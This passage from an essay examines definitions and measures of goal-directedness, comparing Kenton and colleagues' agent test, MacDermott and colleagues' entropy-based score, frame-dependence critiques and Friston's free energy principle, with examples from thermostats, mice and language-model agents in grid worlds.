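Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent also excludes thermostats. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. When the room is below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat responds correctly when someone changes its target by turning the dial, but it can't respond to a change in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Similarly, they count reinforcement learning as an agent but not, in general, the network it produces, because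 the network's weights no longer change.

I think this definition is too strict as a test for telic systems. If a mutation reversed the effect of CheY on a bacterium's motors, the bacterium would swim away from sugar and keep doing so. To count it as an agent, we would have to include the process that created it, natural selection, and both Mayr and Kunnas deny that evolution has goals. The definition seems better suited to the more demanding question of whether a system can take account of the effects of its own actions.

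Language-model agents can often adjust their actions to what is useful for their goal, even though their weights are fixed. Arghal and colleagues tested a model with a prompt that explained what keys and doors do. The model fetched the key when a locked door made the key useful, and usually left it alone when there was no door.

One could object that the model was following a single fixed rule, "fetch the key if there is a door", and that the door was just another input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of the method of Kenton and colleagues. That method requires the researcher to label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which the world works, but gives no criterion for which variables qualify. MacDermott and colleagues draw the same mouse with and without these labels, and the method finds an agent only in the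 version with them.

### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose which variables are the system's decisions, and choose a goal by giving each outcome a utility.
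2. Work out how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of skill, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the level of skill that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the score for random guessing.

For a single decision with *n* options, the formula is:

score = max over β of the average of [ln *p*ᵦ(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *p*ᵦ(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0, the predicted agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision, and the utility of each action includes what it makes possible later.

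Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives the right direction a probability of exactly 0.8. The score is:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system whose decisions can't affect the goal.

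A reliable thermostat also scores 0.69 for each decision to switch the heating on or off, if the goal is a room close to the dial setting. But a thermostat wired backwards gets the same score, because always doing the wrong thing is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative in such cases. The thermostat may also score well for keeping its owner comfortable. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. So if the heating affects the owner's comfort only through the room's temperature, we can't tell from the score that comfort is the real goal.

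The score can vary a lot with the chosen goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid where an agent has to reach a goal square near a cliff while wind pushes it. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal agent at each size. Its score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. When they let an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its behaviour better.

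Anything predictable gets a high score if there is enough freedom in choosing the goal. A hurricane would score very well if its wind speed counted as a decision and the goal was exactly that wind speed. It would probably score badly if the decision was its heading and the goal was to reach warm water. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about language models, which would score highly for producing whatever text they produce. A goal outside the system's own output, such as the emissions of the simulated fund, is more informative.

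The score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, it could hardly have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of going right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that combining their score with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the observed behavior.

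### The case against an objective line

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a particular model fits a system.

The most convincing argument here is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse runs to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or keeping the cheese from other mice. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread. But we can always add another condition to the description, and no experiment can test them all.

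Some of their other arguments are weaker. For example, they imagine a mouse in a grid where every direction leads to a black hole. Moving at random reaches the black hole as well as any other strategy, so the score can't distinguish a mouse that wants to reach it from one that doesn't. But the score would be zero, which seems right, because the mouse's movements provide no evidence either way. MacDermott and colleagues state that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there isn't one.

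Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that goals leave no distinctive trace in the weights, since many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. This is a good reason to doubt that one detector could find a given goal in every network, but it doesn't show that an individual network carries no specification of its goal. Running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed which task it had learned.

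Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general case. They argue that we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", which consists of four choices:

- **A boundary.** A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A thermostat can be the device on the wall or the whole heated room.
- **A source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model.
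- **A standard for goals.** We could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour at all.
- **A standard for adapting.** A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs. We can call that adapting, or we can say that the system never adapts because the rule stays the same.

The last choice explains much of the disagreement about thermostats. For Kunnas, it is enough that the heating responds to the temperature, but Kenton and colleagues require the rule for that response to change.

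Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. They seem right that each judgement requires a choice, but they also call these choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow. They themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by how well each one predicts or explains. Experiments also weaken their point about goals. Many goals fit a thermostat's behaviour on one evening, but far fewer fit what happens when someone turns the dial, opens a window and puts a cold pack on the sensor.

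### Where the boundary goes

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that whether a system counts as goal-directed depends mostly on where its boundary is drawn. Goal-directed systems reach similar end states from many starting points. A self-driving car, for example, can start anywhere in a city and finish in the same car park. A reduction in the number of possible states is a fall in entropy, so Samengo equates goal-directed behaviour with a part of the world whose entropy falls.

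Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left. If there are 100 molecules and each could start on either side, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements at the start and one at the end. The gas has lost 100 bits of entropy, and an observer who couldn't see the demon might say that the gas's goal is to shrink. But the demon's memory now holds 100 bits about where the molecules came from. If the observer includes the demon in the system, the total entropy hasn't changed and the goal disappears.

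Where we draw the system's boundary matters here mainly because the criterion is loose. The red-hot iron on a bench also loses entropy as it cools, and it reaches room temperature from any higher starting temperature. By this standard the iron has a goal when considered alone, but not when considered together with the room. Hurricanes would also qualify, because they keep their order by giving off entropy.

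Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough for someone to attribute a goal, but adds that observers do so only when it helps them predict, which is close to Dennett's view. For example, predicting what a dog will do by assuming it wants to bury its bone is much easier than tracking its neurons. If the demon worked only on weekdays, an observer who assumed that "the gas wants to shrink" would predict less well and would need a better model.

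Someone has to choose where to draw the boundary around a thermostat system, but physics determines what the parts inside it can do. A system that includes the thermostat, the furnace and the room can correct the room's temperature, and adding the house next door doesn't change that ability.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) proposes a criterion for finding boundaries that doesn't rely on an observer's preferences. Under this criterion, a pattern counts as a single thing if each part makes all the other parts more probable. Half a living animal is rare, for example, so finding one half makes the other much more likely to be there. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also have this property, and leaves open what it would mean for such a thing to pursue a goal. Even a perfect method of finding boundaries would therefore not be enough to identify telic systems.

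### Testing a goal within a frame

A measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A train passenger may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and not at all relative to the carriage, and anyone can check whether either figure is right. Rajcic and Søgaard accept something like this reply. They don't object to measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as users state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit.

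The grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues show how such a test can work. The assumed goal was to reach the goal square by a shortest route. If that goal explains the model's moves, the model should do equally well when the map changes but the task stays equally hard. The experimenters made 300 grids of various sizes and numbers of walls. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. An agent that had only learned to go right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed this test.

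A second test gave less support to the assumed goal. Two equally short routes led to the square, and one passed a key that opened nothing. An agent whose only goal was to reach the square would have no reason to prefer that route, but the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the square in 71.4% of runs, slightly less than the 75.5% on matching grids without a key. The experimenters had chosen to describe the model as pursuing the square, but the results counted against that description.

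Once we have decided that a thermostat system includes the room and the furnace, we can predict how much turning up the dial will warm the room. The thermometer reading will be the same whether we call the thermostat goal-directed or a mere device.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a theory under which almost everything seems to have goals. It begins with a boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. In an animal, the blanket includes the senses, through which the world affects the animal, and the muscles, through which the animal affects the world.

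According to Friston's free energy principle, we can describe a system that has such a boundary and keeps its characteristic form as if it were trying to avoid surprises. More exactly, it keeps down a quantity called variational free energy:

*F* = −ln P(*o*) + Σ Q(*s*) ln(Q(*s*)/P(*s* | *o*))

Here *o* is what the system senses and *s* is the hidden state of the world. P is a model of how the two are related, and Q is the system's current guess about *s*. The first term measures how surprising the observation is. The second, which is never negative, measures how far the guess is from the best one.

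Suppose the model gives an observation a probability of 0.2, so the first term is 1.61. Given that observation, the room is cold with probability 0.8. If the system's guess is 0.5, the second term is 0.22 and *F* is 1.83. Improving the guess to 0.8 reduces the second term to zero and lowers *F* to 1.61. To lower it further, the system has to act so that it senses something less surprising. For example, an animal that feels too hot can improve its guess by concluding that it is hot, or change what it senses by moving into the shade.

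But a system's "expectations" are roughly the states it usually occupies, so anything that keeps returning to those states will seem to fulfil them. A ball in a bowl does this when it returns to the bottom, which is another form of Bedau's equilibrium problem, and a hurricane does it when it rebuilds its eyewall. Markov blankets also fit inside one another, from cells to organisms to societies. In *Carving teleology at its joints* (2024), Beni and Friston accept that this leads to "agency and teleonomy all the way down", though they warn against treating every feature of these models as a literal feature of the world.

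### How far ahead a system looks

Beni and Friston try to recover Mayr's distinction by asking how far into the future a system's model reaches. A cup of tea cools at a rate that depends only on the present temperature difference between it and its surroundings. Someone who thinks the tea may be too hot can imagine what would happen if she added cold milk, or take a small sip to find out how hot it is. Her model includes her own possible actions and what each would lead to. She therefore minimises *expected* free energy, which is how undesirable she expects an action's outcome to be (a burnt tongue, for example) minus the information she expects to gain from the action.

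On one account, the more advanced kind of goal-directedness belongs only to systems that have a model of what their actions would lead to, which excludes the weather and evolution. The same account grants a cooling cup of tea a rudimentary kind of goal and says that negative feedback can describe how it cools. That description is misleading, because the cup, like a cooling iron, has no means of measuring an error.

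Beni and Friston's criterion separates systems that plan from systems that don't. This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between telic and non-telic systems, because many systems with a specification and a working sensor don't plan. A thermostat responds only to the present temperature, so the criterion would group it with the tea and the hurricane. Beni and Friston also give a single cell as an example of something that may lack the advanced kind, which would put *E. coli* in the same group.

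Language-model agents are more plausibly planners. Arghal and colleagues could partly decode several of a model's future moves from its activations before it had written out any reasoning. This doesn't prove that the model had worked out where those moves would lead. A better test would be to tell an agent that one of its actions now has a different effect and see whether its plan changes, which is close to the test Kenton and colleagues propose.

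Which side of this line AlphaGo falls on would depend on whether it uses search. Its policy network can play well by reacting to the board, and a separate search program can be added to explore possible continuations before each move. Unless the network has learned to look ahead internally, only the version with the search program would count as a planner, although both would appear to an opponent to be playing to win.
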